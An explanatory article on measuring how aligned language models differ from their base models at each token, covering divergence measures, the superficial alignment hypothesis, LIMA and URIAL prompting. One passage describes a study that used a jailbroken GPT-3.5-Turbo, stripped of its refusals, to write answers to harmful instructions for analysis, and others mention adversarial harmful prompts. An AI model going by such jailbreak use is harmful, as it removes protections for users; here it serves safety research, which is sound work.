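# Where aligned and base language models differ, token by token

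## What is being compared?

A large language model is a program that calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT begin as base models, which developers train only to predict text, much of it from the internet. The developer then trains the same network further to follow instructions, suit people's preferences and refuse harmful requests, which produces an aligned model. The developers of model families such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen have published both versions, so anyone with the hardware can give the two the same text and compare what each would write next. Researchers have done this since 2023, mostly to find out how much the second round of training changes.

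### Tokens and next-token distributions

The pieces of text are tokens. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* gives the example "tiktoken is great!", which is split into "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!", with each space included in the same token as the word after it. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), an early study of the differences between base and aligned models, discusses a token "Rem", the first piece of "Remember".

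Given some text, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to one, and together they are called the next-token distribution. After "The president of the United States in 2006 was", a decent model might put 90 percent on " George" and spread the rest over " the", " Bush" and tens of thousands of other tokens. The 90 percent is invented, but the shape of the distribution is typical.

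To produce a response, the software picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It goes on until the model produces a token that marks the end. The software can take the most probable token every time, which is greedy decoding, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is sampling. Either way it never goes back to revise a token, and each choice affects all the distributions after it. The probability of a whole sequence is therefore a product with one factor per position:

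$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The prefix is everything to the right of the bar, meaning the prompt plus any part of the response that already exists. A next-token distribution always depends on a prefix, and much of the argument over these comparisons is about which prefix the base model was given.

### From base model to aligned model

A base model's training does not single out questions as things to answer. Questions on the web often appear in lists, so another question is a good prediction of what comes next. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes the problem with the base model GPT-3 to its training, which taught it to predict the next word of internet text rather than do what a user wants. In OpenAI's example, the prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences.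 GPT-3 continued with similar requests about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution.

Writing extra questions is one of four behaviors that Lin and colleagues describe in base models. The others are repeating the question, adding background to it, and giving a rambling or unhelpful answer. Lambert (2025) gives an example of the last in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, an aligned model built on the same base, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both models named the right president, but they differed in what they wrote next and in whether they stopped.

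Three kinds of training account for most of the change from one sort of model to the other.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token prediction on different text. People, or another model, write good answers to sample prompts, and training raises the probability of each token of those answers given the tokens before it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage of turning GPT-3 into the aligned model InstructGPT. SFT mainly teaches the model the question-and-answer format.

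Training on human preferences works on whole responses. Ouyang and colleagues had people rank several responses to the same prompt, trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings, and then used reinforcement learning to make responses with high predicted scores more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Unlike SFT, it also shows the model which responses to avoid. Lambert regards its effect as largely stylistic, but he argues in an appendix that style is a large part of what makes an answer useful.

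Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a maths answer is right. Lambert, whose group coined the term in late 2024, describes it as a way to raise performance in fields where such checks exist. In both RLVR and RLHF, the model learns from responses it generated itself, whereas SFT trains it to imitate text from elsewhere. This difference affects how widely the changes spread.

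"Aligned" is a loose word for the models these methods produce. Some have had only SFT, and some of the models in reasoning studies went straight from pretraining to RLVR on mathematics. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, prefer to call such models "adapted", to avoid confusion with what AI safety researchers mean by alignment. The methods all change the network's weights but leave its vocabulary essentially unchanged, which makes a token-by-token comparison possible.

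### One text, two models

Letting two models each write their own answer to the same question works poorly for comparing them token by token. Once the answers differ in a single word, the models are continuing different texts. By the twentieth token, a difference between their distributions could come from the training or from the nineteen tokens before it.

Researchers therefore compare the two models on the same text. In Lin and colleagues' procedure, the aligned model first answers a question by greedy decoding, and the researchers store its answer and its distribution at every position. They then give the base model the question alone and record its distribution for the first position. For the second position they give it the question and the aligned model's first token, for the third the question and the first two tokens, and so on to the end of the answer. At each position there are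 now two distributions over the same vocabulary after the same prefix, and only the model differs. There are several ways to turn such a pair into a number.

The aligned model writes the answer, and the base model only assigns probabilities to the next token at each position. Suppose the base model puts most of its probability on "What" at the first position, but the aligned answer begins with "Thank". The base model's prefix for the second position then includes "Thank", even though it may be a word the base model would almost never have produced there. By position 100, the base model's distribution shows how it would continue 99 tokens of a fluent, well-organized answer from an assistant. Only at the first position does the comparison show what the base model would do with the question on its own.

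None of this is a mistake in the method, as long as one is clear about what it measures. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba applies the method to RLVR. They treat the trained model's text as a "reference path", and the differences along it as a measure of how much the base model would have to change to emulate the trained one. That description is accurate, and it is useful because people in this field easily mistake "agrees along this path" for "would have taken this path".

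A smaller difficulty is that aligned models are built to take prompts in a chat format, with special markers around each turn, and a base model may have had little or no training on those markers. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish after chat-formatted prompts. The study gave the base model a plain-text prompt instead, but then the two models no longer had the same prefix, and the paper acknowledges that its comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of the format. Any study of this kind has to choose between using a format the base model may not handle and giving the two models different prompts. The choice probably matters most for the first few tokens, when the prompt is nearly all the context the model has.

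### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea behind these comparisons predates them. In its 2022 announcement, OpenAI suggested that its training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. It reasoned that the training could teach little that was new because it used less than 2 percent of the compute and data of pretraining.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) formulated this idea as the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already write in many styles, including that of a helpful assistant, and alignment selects that one. Zhou and colleagues inferred that if alignment is largely about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to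 align a model.

LIMA tested whether a small set of examples is enough to align a base model. The researchers fine-tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and responses, with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 test prompts with those of the leading assistants of April 2023. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43 percent of the time, Claude's 46 percent, Google Bard's 58 percent, and 65 percent for OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had been trained with RLHF. In a side experiment on a smaller model, up to sixteen times as much data of the same kind did not improve the grades ChatGPT gave. Adding 30 example dialogues to LIMA's training data raised the share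 of excellent turns in conversation from 45.2 to 76.1 percent.

These results are striking for so little data, but they support the hypothesis less firmly than Zhou and colleagues suggest. The hypothesis predicts that a few examples will be enough, but confirming this doesn't show that alignment in general teaches only format, since a million examples might teach something that a thousand don't. Votes between two chat answers also reward format heavily, so they are a poor way to detect anything else that longer training might add. Lambert makes roughly the same complaint, writing that a few thousand samples can greatly improve a model's results on chat evaluations, but that the gains don't always carry over to harder capabilities. He now thinks the hypothesis is wrong, chiefly because reinforcement learning on math problems can raise a base model's scores on a range of reasoning tests. The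 compute argument has weakened too. By his figures, about 5 percent of the compute for DeepSeek R1, the model that made RLVR famous, was used after pretraining, and the share has been growing in frontier models.

The hypothesis still has defenders. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) uses it to explain how fine-tuning on 1,000 samples could make a model reason as well as OpenAI's o1-preview. On this account, the samples taught the model to lay out reasoning it could already do. That is plausible for this experiment, but an experiment with 1,000 samples can't support the much stronger claim that no amount of later training can elicit a capability absent from pretraining.

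Part of the trouble is that nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats". Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task with access to the model's weights. On this definition, the hypothesis is that access to a pretrained model greatly shortens the program needed for many tasks. They found programs of about 151 kilobytes that performed strongly on some of their tasks. But getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained could take programs of megabytes or even gigabytes, and post-training cut this length by several orders of magnitude. So an ability may be present after pretraining but hard to access, and later training can make it much easier to access even if it adds no knowledge.

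### Two readings of agreement

Lin and colleagues considered LIMA's evidence indirect, so they looked for more direct evidence in next-token distributions. If alignment mostly teaches format, the aligned and base models should differ at tokens that set an answer's tone or structure and agree at tokens that carry its content. Lin and colleagues reported broadly this pattern for the models of 2023.

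Agreement at a position can mean two things, and they describe it both ways. Where the two distributions are very similar, they write that alignment training "has minimal impact on this position". On this reading, the base model's behavior is still in place there, and the number of positions that agree measures how much of that behavior survives. Elsewhere they write that base models behave much like aligned ones "when given an appropriate context as a prefix". On the second reading, the agreement owes much to the prefix, because the base model was built to predict text well and is following the aligned text as it would follow any other.

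Their own example fits either one. The answer to the question was "Chihuahua", and the base model could produce that fluently once it had the opening "Thank you for asking! The". Training evidently didn't need to supply that answer. But the opening came from the aligned model, and without it the base model might have repeated the question or added three more questions.

Under both readings, the models agree after this prefix. The readings differ on what the base model would have done if it had written the prefix itself. Comparing the models on a fixed text can't answer that question, because the base model doesn't write any of the text. Answering it requires experiments that change the prefix or let the base model continue by itself.

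## How is the difference at each position measured?

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a base model and an aligned model made from it.
2. Choose a set of prompts.
3. Get one or more responses to each prompt, from either model or from somewhere else.
4. Run both models over every prompt and response, and store the two next-token distributions at each position.
5. Turn each pair of distributions into a number.
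6. Average the numbers over the responses, separately for each position.

The divergence profile is the plot of these averages against position. Step 4 takes less computation than one might expect, because the response already exists. Neither model has to generate text, and the usual kind of network calculates the distributions for all positions of a finished text in one pass.

Measuring the difference involves difficult choices, starting with which prompts to use. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which proposes a way of training reasoning models for safety, compares its aligned model with the base model on two sets of prompts. The KL divergence stays high throughout the response on safety prompts but very low on general prompts. Either plot alone would give the wrong idea of how much the training changed the model.

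### Measures based on one token

Suppose the vocabulary had only five words, and the two models gave these invented probabilities for the first word of an answer:

| | Thank | The | What | I | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Base model | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The aligned model's most probable word is "Thank", so greedy decoding picks it. "Thank" is the base model's fifth most probable word, so its base rank is 5. Lin and colleagues call a position unshifted if the base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is above 3, so this position is shifted.

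Later studies keep the idea but change the details. *The Imitation Game* (2026) uses the same three classes and, for shifted tokens, also divides the base rank by the token's rank in the trained model. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) treats the cut-off of 3 as an adjustable setting. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) takes the difference between the two ranks. Using the trained model's rank makes sense when the text is sampled, because a sampled token can be unlikely in both models. Its high base rank then reflects chance in sampling rather than training.

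Base rank is easy to explain, but it doesn't measure how far apart the probabilities are. Lin and colleagues describe a shifted token as one the base model is rather unlikely to produce, and a marginal token as one it is still likely to produce. These descriptions are often right, but not always. If a base model spreads its probability evenly over ten opening tokens, the one in fourth place counts as shifted but still has a 10 percent chance. If it puts 0.998 on one token, the token in second place counts as marginal but has a probability of at most 0.002. Averages of ranks are even less reliable, because ranks run into the tens of thousands. Among 1,000 responses, a single token with base rank 5,000 adds 5 to the average.

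Suppose that at a later position in the answer, the aligned model gives one word a probability of 0.98 and four others 0.005 each, while the base model gives the first word 0.40 and the other four 0.15 each. The base rank is 1, so the position counts as unshifted, and with greedy decoding both models would write the same word. With sampling, the base model would write another word 60 percent of the time, and the aligned model only 2 percent.

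The base probability of the aligned token shows some of this. It is 0.05 at the opening position and 0.40 at the later one. But it is hard to interpret without the aligned model's probability for the same token. A base probability of 0.2 means a large change if the aligned model gives the token 0.95, but may mean no change if the aligned model also gives it 0.2, as can happen where many continuations are equally good. The base probability also doesn't show how the base model spread the rest of its probability over other tokens.

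### Measures based on the whole distribution

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence uses every token in the vocabulary. With $p$ for the aligned model's distribution and $q$ for the base model's, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

KL is computed by dividing the first model's probability for each token $v$ by the second model's, taking the logarithm, and averaging the results using the first model's probabilities as weights. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. KL is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. At the opening position, "Thank" contributes 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.05), or about 1.85, and the other four words together subtract 0.33, leaving 1.52 nats. Since $e^{1.52}$ is about 4.6, a word drawn from the aligned model is, on a geometric average, 4.6 times as probable under the aligned model as under the base model.

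Putting the base model first weights each token by its probability under the base model instead of the aligned one. At the opening position $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \parallel p)$ is 1.03 nats, most of it from "What" and "The", which are common in the base model and much rarer in the aligned one. At the later position KL is 0.81 nats with the aligned model first and 1.68 with the base model first. KL is therefore larger at the opening position when the aligned model comes first, but larger at the later position when the base model does.

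Roughly speaking, KL with the aligned model first is large where training promoted tokens the base model rarely produces, and KL with the base model first is large where training nearly eliminated tokens the base model often produces. A study that plots KL should state the order, which Lin and colleagues don't do where they present their curve. The literature on training calls the two orders "forward" and "reverse" KL. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, defines them by which distribution stays fixed. Forward KL puts the fixed reference first, and reverse KL puts the model in training first. If the base model is the reference, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q)$ above is the reverse KL.

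KL has no upper limit. If the aligned model is nearly certain of a token and the base model gives it a probability of one in a billion, that token contributes more than 20 nats. If the base model gives it zero probability, the KL is infinite.

Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both the choice of order and the infinities. It compares each model with the average of the two:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \parallel m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

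It comes to 0.26 nats at the opening position and 0.23 at the later one, and it can never exceed log 2, about 0.69.

The Qwen Pilot Team gives three reasons for preferring JS to KL in *Sparse but Critical*. JS is symmetric, so there is no order to choose. It is bounded, so a few extreme positions can't dominate an average. It also stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability. This happens constantly in the team's data because limited memory forced them to keep only the top part of each distribution, and JS is clearly the better choice for handling those zeros. The other two reasons are weaker. Because JS is symmetric, it doesn't distinguish promoting tokens from eliminating them. Because it is bounded, it can hide how extreme a change was. If the aligned model is certain of a token, JS is about 0.69 nats whether the base model gave that token one chance in a thousand or one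 in a billion, while KL with the aligned model first rises from 6.9 to 20.7 nats.

Total variation distance has the plainest meaning of these measures. It is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{v} |p(v) - q(v)|$$

Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities the two models give to any set of tokens. At the opening position, that set is just "Thank", which has a probability of 0.70 in one model and 0.05 in the other, so the distance is 0.65. At the later position, the distance is 0.58. Total variation is insensitive to large relative changes in the probabilities of rare tokens. If training cuts a token's probability from 1 percent to one in a million, the distance is only about 0.01, even if that token is the usual start of a harmful answer.

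Top-k overlap is the number of tokens that appear in both models' k most probable, divided by k. At the opening position, the aligned model's top two words are "Thank" and "The", and the base model's are "The" and "What", so the top-2 overlap is one half. *Sparse but Critical* uses this measure to test whether training brings in new candidates or rearranges the old ones. The overlap doesn't depend on the order or probabilities of the tokens within each list. When one token has a probability of 0.99, the other nine in the top ten share at most 0.01, but they still make up nine-tenths of the score.

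| Measure | Opening position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Base rank | 5 (shifted) | 1 (unshifted) |
| Base probability of the aligned token | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| KL, aligned model first | 1.52 nats | 0.81 nats |
| KL, base model first | 1.03 nats | 1.68 nats |
| JS divergence | 0.26 nats | 0.23 nats |
| Total variation distance | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 1 |

Base rank and top-1 overlap show no change from training at the later position, while JS and total variation show almost as much change there as at the opening position. Rank is a reasonable guide for someone who only uses greedy decoding, but measures based on the whole distribution are better for sampled text, which is what most users of chat assistants get.

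### From positions to whole responses

KL has one useful property that the other measures lack. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the probabilities that the aligned and base models give to whole responses. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t} \sim P} \Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \parallel q(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big) \Big]$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the part of the response before position $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prefixes sampled from the aligned model. $T$ is the maximum length, and positions after the end of a response count as zero. The formula is the chain rule for KL. It holds because the probability of a sequence is a product over its positions, so the log ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log ratios at each position.

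The sum equals the KL of whole responses, on average, only if the text is sampled from the first model in the KL. Suppose an aligned model opens with "Sorry" 99 percent of the time and "Sure" 1 percent of the time, while the base model uses each half the time. The KL of the aligned model from the base model at that position is 0.64 nats. Suppose the response ends after one more position, where the KL is 0 after "Sorry" and 3 nats after "Sure". The KL of whole responses is then 0.64 + 0.01 × 3, or 0.67 nats. The aligned model's greedy answer begins with "Sorry", so its sum is 0.64. If someone else wrote an answer that begins with "Sure", its sum would be 3.64. Both sums are correct for those texts, but neither is the KL between the models' responses.

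Ordinary JS values are fine for describing single positions, but they don't add up to the JS of whole responses. An appendix to *Sparse but Critical* derives a version whose terms do add up exactly. Instead of weighting the two models equally, its mixture $m$ weights each in proportion to the probability it gave to the prefix. A hundred tokens into an aligned answer, the base model has usually given that prefix a far smaller probability than the aligned model has, so nearly all the weight goes to the aligned model and the term for that position is close to zero. The terms can't all stay large in a long response, because they add up to the JS of whole responses, which can't exceed log 2 at any length.

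### Whose text the models read

Lin and colleagues use the aligned model's greedy answer, which suits base rank because every token in the text is the aligned model's first choice. But the greedy answer is only one of many the model might give, and sampled answers are more representative. For *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen team sampled 32 responses to each competition maths problem from the RLVR-trained model.

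The base model can supply the text instead. The comparison then shows how the aligned model would continue the base model's draft at each position. The chain rule holds on such text only if the base model comes first in the KL. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses this kind of text for a related comparison, between a "teacher" model with an extra passage in its prompt and "student" models without it. The starting model, which the paper calls Base, wrote 500 responses to harmful prompts, half of them plain and half adversarial. The study then averaged the KL in both orders at each of the first 512 positions. This average is symmetric, like JS, but has no upper limit.

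A third model can also write the text. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, generated answers to 330 harmful instructions with a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that had been jailbroken so it no longer refused them. They then computed KL along those answers for pairs of Llama and Gemma models, with the aligned model first. This shows what a well-aligned model would do partway through a harmful answer, a position it would almost never reach when writing its own text. Using outside text also lets researchers give several pairs of models the same input. When each aligned model writes its own answers, two profiles can differ because the answers differ. In a separate experiment on fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues sampled text from the fine-tuned model and put that model first, the combination the chain rule requires.

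### Estimating the numbers

In principle, step 5 requires no estimation because both distributions are known, but the distributions are large. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a 1,000-token response produces 150 million probabilities from each model. *KDRL* (2025), a method in which a model learns partly from a teacher model, avoids storing them all by keeping only the teacher's top tokens and rescaling their probabilities to add up to one.

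Such shortcuts change the result. If only "Thank" and "The" are kept at the opening position, their two KL terms add up to 1.70 nats instead of 1.52. Rescaling both models' probabilities first gives a KL of 1.36. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) compute the terms for the top tokens exactly, draw one token at random from the rest, and weight its term to account for the tokens they didn't draw. The result is correct on average however many top tokens are kept, but it is noisier than leaving out the rest. In a synthetic test of the gradients used in training, leaving out the rest gave a smaller error until the number of samples was large enough.

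*Sparse but Critical* truncates the distributions differently, to match how the software sampled the responses. For each model, it keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities total at least 0.7, and drops the rest. In the five-word example, this leaves only "Thank" for the aligned model at the opening position, and "The" and "What" for the base model. The models now share no words, so JS rises from 0.26 to its maximum of 0.69. At the later position, it falls from 0.23 to 0.18. Wherever both models give the same token at least 0.7, JS is exactly zero, even if one gives it 0.71 and the other 0.99. Truncation can therefore exaggerate large differences and erase small ones, which would make the effect of training look more concentrated than it is. The team repeated the calculation with estimates of the full distributions and still found near-zero divergence at most positions, so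 truncation doesn't explain the paper's main result.

The KL between whole responses has to be estimated, because the number of possible responses is unlimited. The usual method is to sample responses from the first model and average the log ratio of their probabilities under the two models. This estimate is correct on average but noisy. At the opening position, drawing "Thank" would contribute 2.64 and drawing "The" −0.98, so a small sample can give a negative estimate, although KL is never negative.

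Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, replace the log ratio of the sampled token with the exact KL at that position, then sum this divergence profile over the response. They prove that the result is correct on average, never negative, and no noisier than the usual estimate. They tested it on GPT-2, a small, old model, before and after training to write positive film reviews. Both methods estimated the KL at 6.76 nats. With one sampled response per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the usual method and 0.11 for theirs. A popular correction that keeps the estimates positive averaged 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54. Amini and colleagues attribute its noise to rare samples, often negative reviews, that were far more probable under the original model.

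Rounding causes a different problem where the two distributions are nearly the same. Some terms in the KL sum are then positive and others negative, and they almost cancel. If the probabilities differ by about one part in a thousand, each term is about a thousandth of its token's probability, but the total is less than a millionth of a nat. Computers store a limited number of digits, and Amos shows that rounding errors can exceed such a total or turn it into exactly zero. People often run language models in 16-bit formats, which makes this worse. The errors are usually too small to see on an ordinary plot, but they matter more on a logarithmic scale or when someone counts the positions with exactly zero divergence.

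The way divergence is averaged over responses also matters. If nine positions in ten have a divergence of 0.01 and one in ten has 2, the mean is about 0.21 and the median is 0.01. A reader who saw only the mean might infer a moderate change everywhere, while one who saw only the median might infer almost no change. *Sparse but Critical* plots both with percentile bands, which is sensible when a few positions account for most of the total.

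Responses also differ in length. If only 50 of 1,000 answers reach position 800, the average there rests on 50 values, and with the same spread its standard error is about 4.5 times as large as at the start. Those 50 answers also come from prompts that call for long answers, so a profile can rise or fall because the set of prompts has changed, even if nothing changes within any single response. *Think Outside the Policy* warns that absolute positions can mislead when lengths vary. *Sparse but Critical* divides each position by the length of its response, which keeps every response in the average from beginning to end and lines up the endings. But the tenth token of a short answer then shares a point on the plot with the hundredth token of an answer ten times as long, which blurs the early tokens that many of these studies are about.

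The effects of a token's position and its type are also hard to separate. A word such as "Sorry" mostly occurs at the start of a response, where the divergence may be high for every token. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* therefore splits the average KL of each type of token into a baseline, which is the average KL of all tokens at the positions where that type occurs, and a residual, which is the remainder. If a type has a high average but a residual near zero, its average is high because of where it occurs. The study applies this only to types that appear at least 15 times, which excludes most of the vocabulary but keeps the common openings and connectives.

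## Which tokens differ in ordinary answers?

Lin and colleagues counted shifted tokens in three pairs of models from 2023, each with about 7 billion parameters. The first pair was Llama-2 and Llama-2-Chat, which Meta aligned with SFT and RLHF. In the chat model's answers to 1,000 prompts, 77.7 percent of the tokens were unshifted, meaning the base model also ranked them first, 14.5 percent were marginal, and 7.8 percent were shifted. The other pairs were Llama-2 with Vicuna and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct, whose developers used only SFT. The paper reports a shifted share of 5 to 7 percent across the three pairs, slightly below the 7.8 percent for Llama-2-Chat. The project page, *Alignment as Token Distribution Shifts* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), gives 5 to 8 percent.

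The differences were largest near the start of the response. The average base rank fell below 5 soon after the fifth token. KL divergence also fell, while the base model's probability for the aligned token kept rising until it was close to 1.

Lin and colleagues conclude that alignment affects "only a very small fraction of tokens", which is still a fair number in a long answer. Llama-2-Chat's answers averaged 247 words, or roughly 330 tokens. At the rates above, about 26 of those tokens were shifted, and about 73 were not the base model's most likely token. Under greedy decoding, the base model would have diverged from the aligned answer at the first of those 73.

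Two hundred of the 1,000 prompts came from collections of harmful requests, so the averages mix ordinary answers with refusals and warnings.

The 77.7 percent figure is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because much of any text is easy to predict. On one of the study's demonstration pages, hosted by the Allen Institute for AI, an aligned model answers a question about kickball. The tokenizer splits "Kickball" into "K", "ick" and "ball". Because the question mentions kickball, almost any English-language model would continue "K" with "ick" and "ball". The full stop after each list number is about as predictable. Some of the 77.7 percent would therefore match regardless of the training. A useful baseline would be how often the base model's first choice matches text written by an unrelated model.

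Other kinds of training produce similar percentages. *ADEPT* (2025) applies the same three classes to continued pretraining, in which a model gets more next-token training on text from a specialised field. For conventional continued pretraining in medicine, it reports 75.6 percent of tokens unshifted, 18.8 percent marginal and 5.6 percent shifted. These figures are close to those for Llama-2-Chat, although such training is meant to add knowledge. In *The Imitation Game*, SFT on reasoning data left 78.9 percent unshifted and 5.5 percent shifted. Whether alignment is superficial depends on which tokens shifted, so the percentages can't show it.

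*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) compared the text that Llama-3 and Qwen3 base models write on their own. The Llama-3 models repeated themselves more, and the paper concludes that the Qwen3 models' responses were already closer to what evaluations of assistants favor. A recent base model may therefore match its aligned version partly because it learned to write like an assistant before alignment.

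### Style and content

Many of the shifted tokens that Lin and colleagues list belong to the conventions of assistant answers:

- **Openings:** "Thank", "Hello", "Of" (course), "Great" (question)
- **Lists:** "Here" (are some), "including", "1"
- **Warnings and refusals:** "However", "Instead", "cannot", "sorry"
- **Closings:** "Rem", which begins "Remember", and phrases that invite another question

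The kickball answer has most of these conventions. It opens with "Of course!", gives six numbered points and ends with an offer of more help. It also incorrectly says that each team has a bat, though kickball doesn't use one.

A maths answer shows how style and content can shift together. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, gave a base and an aligned model a question about the cost of 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen mini cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen mini cheesecakes at $55. The base model on its own wrote a "Solution" heading, added the three prices and answered $203. The aligned model explained its plan, worked out each product in a numbered list and reached the correct total, $694. Along the aligned answer, the two models' first choices differed at these tokens:

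| Part of the answer | Aligned model's token, with the base model's first choice in brackets |
|---|---|
| Opening sentence | To (##), find (solve), of (comma), calculate (find), cost (total) |
| List and calculations | 1 (The), Don- (The), x (cost), 2 (blank), 2 (6) |
| Total | 6 (8) |
| Closing sentence | There- (##), that (is), at (was), is (was) |

This list includes both marginal and shifted tokens because Chen and colleagues count every position where the models' first choices differ. Most of the fifteen differences concern wording or layout. For example, "To" replaces the two hash signs that begin a heading, and "calculate" replaces "find". But one is the 6 that begins the total, $694. The base model would still have started the total with an 8, even after the three correct products. This digit counts the same as "To", although it determines whether the answer is right.

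Changes like this one are easy to miss in a list of the most frequent shifted tokens. "However" can appear in hundreds of answers, whereas a corrected digit, name or date is different each time. Even if half of all shifted positions involved content, the top of the list would probably still be full of stylistic tokens. The lists are convincing evidence that alignment changes style, but weaker evidence that it changes little else. Sorting a random sample of shifted positions by hand would be a better test.

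### Prompting instead of training

Lin and colleagues also had base models write whole answers, with a prompt in place of alignment training. Their method, URIAL (short for "untuned LLMs with restyled in-context alignment"), relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without changing its weights.

The URIAL prompt is 1,011 tokens long. It begins with a description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, followed by three questions with model answers. One question is about renewable energy, one asks how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and one asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. Lin and colleagues wrote the answers in the style of ChatGPT. The answers typically open with a friendly restatement of the question, continue with a numbered list and end with a short summary. In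 the answer about torture, the assistant declines, sympathises and suggests something better to do. The user's question comes last, and the base model continues from there.

GPT-4 rated the answers to the 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT rated the answers to the 200 harmful ones for safety. The average scores were:

| Base model | Without examples | With URIAL | Aligned version |
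|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Three examples in a plain style brought Llama-2 7B only to 3.18, so the style of the examples accounts for much of the gain. In one case the aligned model seemed to have lost a fact. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral-Instruct answered no, while base Mistral with URIAL correctly answered that the company was now Meta.

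These scores are impressive for a 671-word prompt. But the average gives credit for engagement and clarity, which the prompt's examples demonstrate, and several of the scores are near the top of the scale. Lin and colleagues don't recommend URIAL as a general replacement for training, and they name coding, mathematics and interactive agents as areas that may still need it.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more models with MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10. A selection of their results:

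| Base model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, aligned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the aligned version on the first turn only with Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama-2 70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. Between Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B, the first-turn score with URIAL barely changed, while the aligned version's score rose by about 1.6 points. A three-example prompt didn't reproduce whatever Meta added to its alignment training between those two releases. The original result therefore seems specific to the aligned models of 2023, which were easier to match.

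The second-turn scores are low at least partly because URIAL's examples contain only one turn each. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, the second-turn score of Llama-3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, and adding more two-turn examples raised it to 6.71. The aligned version still scored a full point higher.

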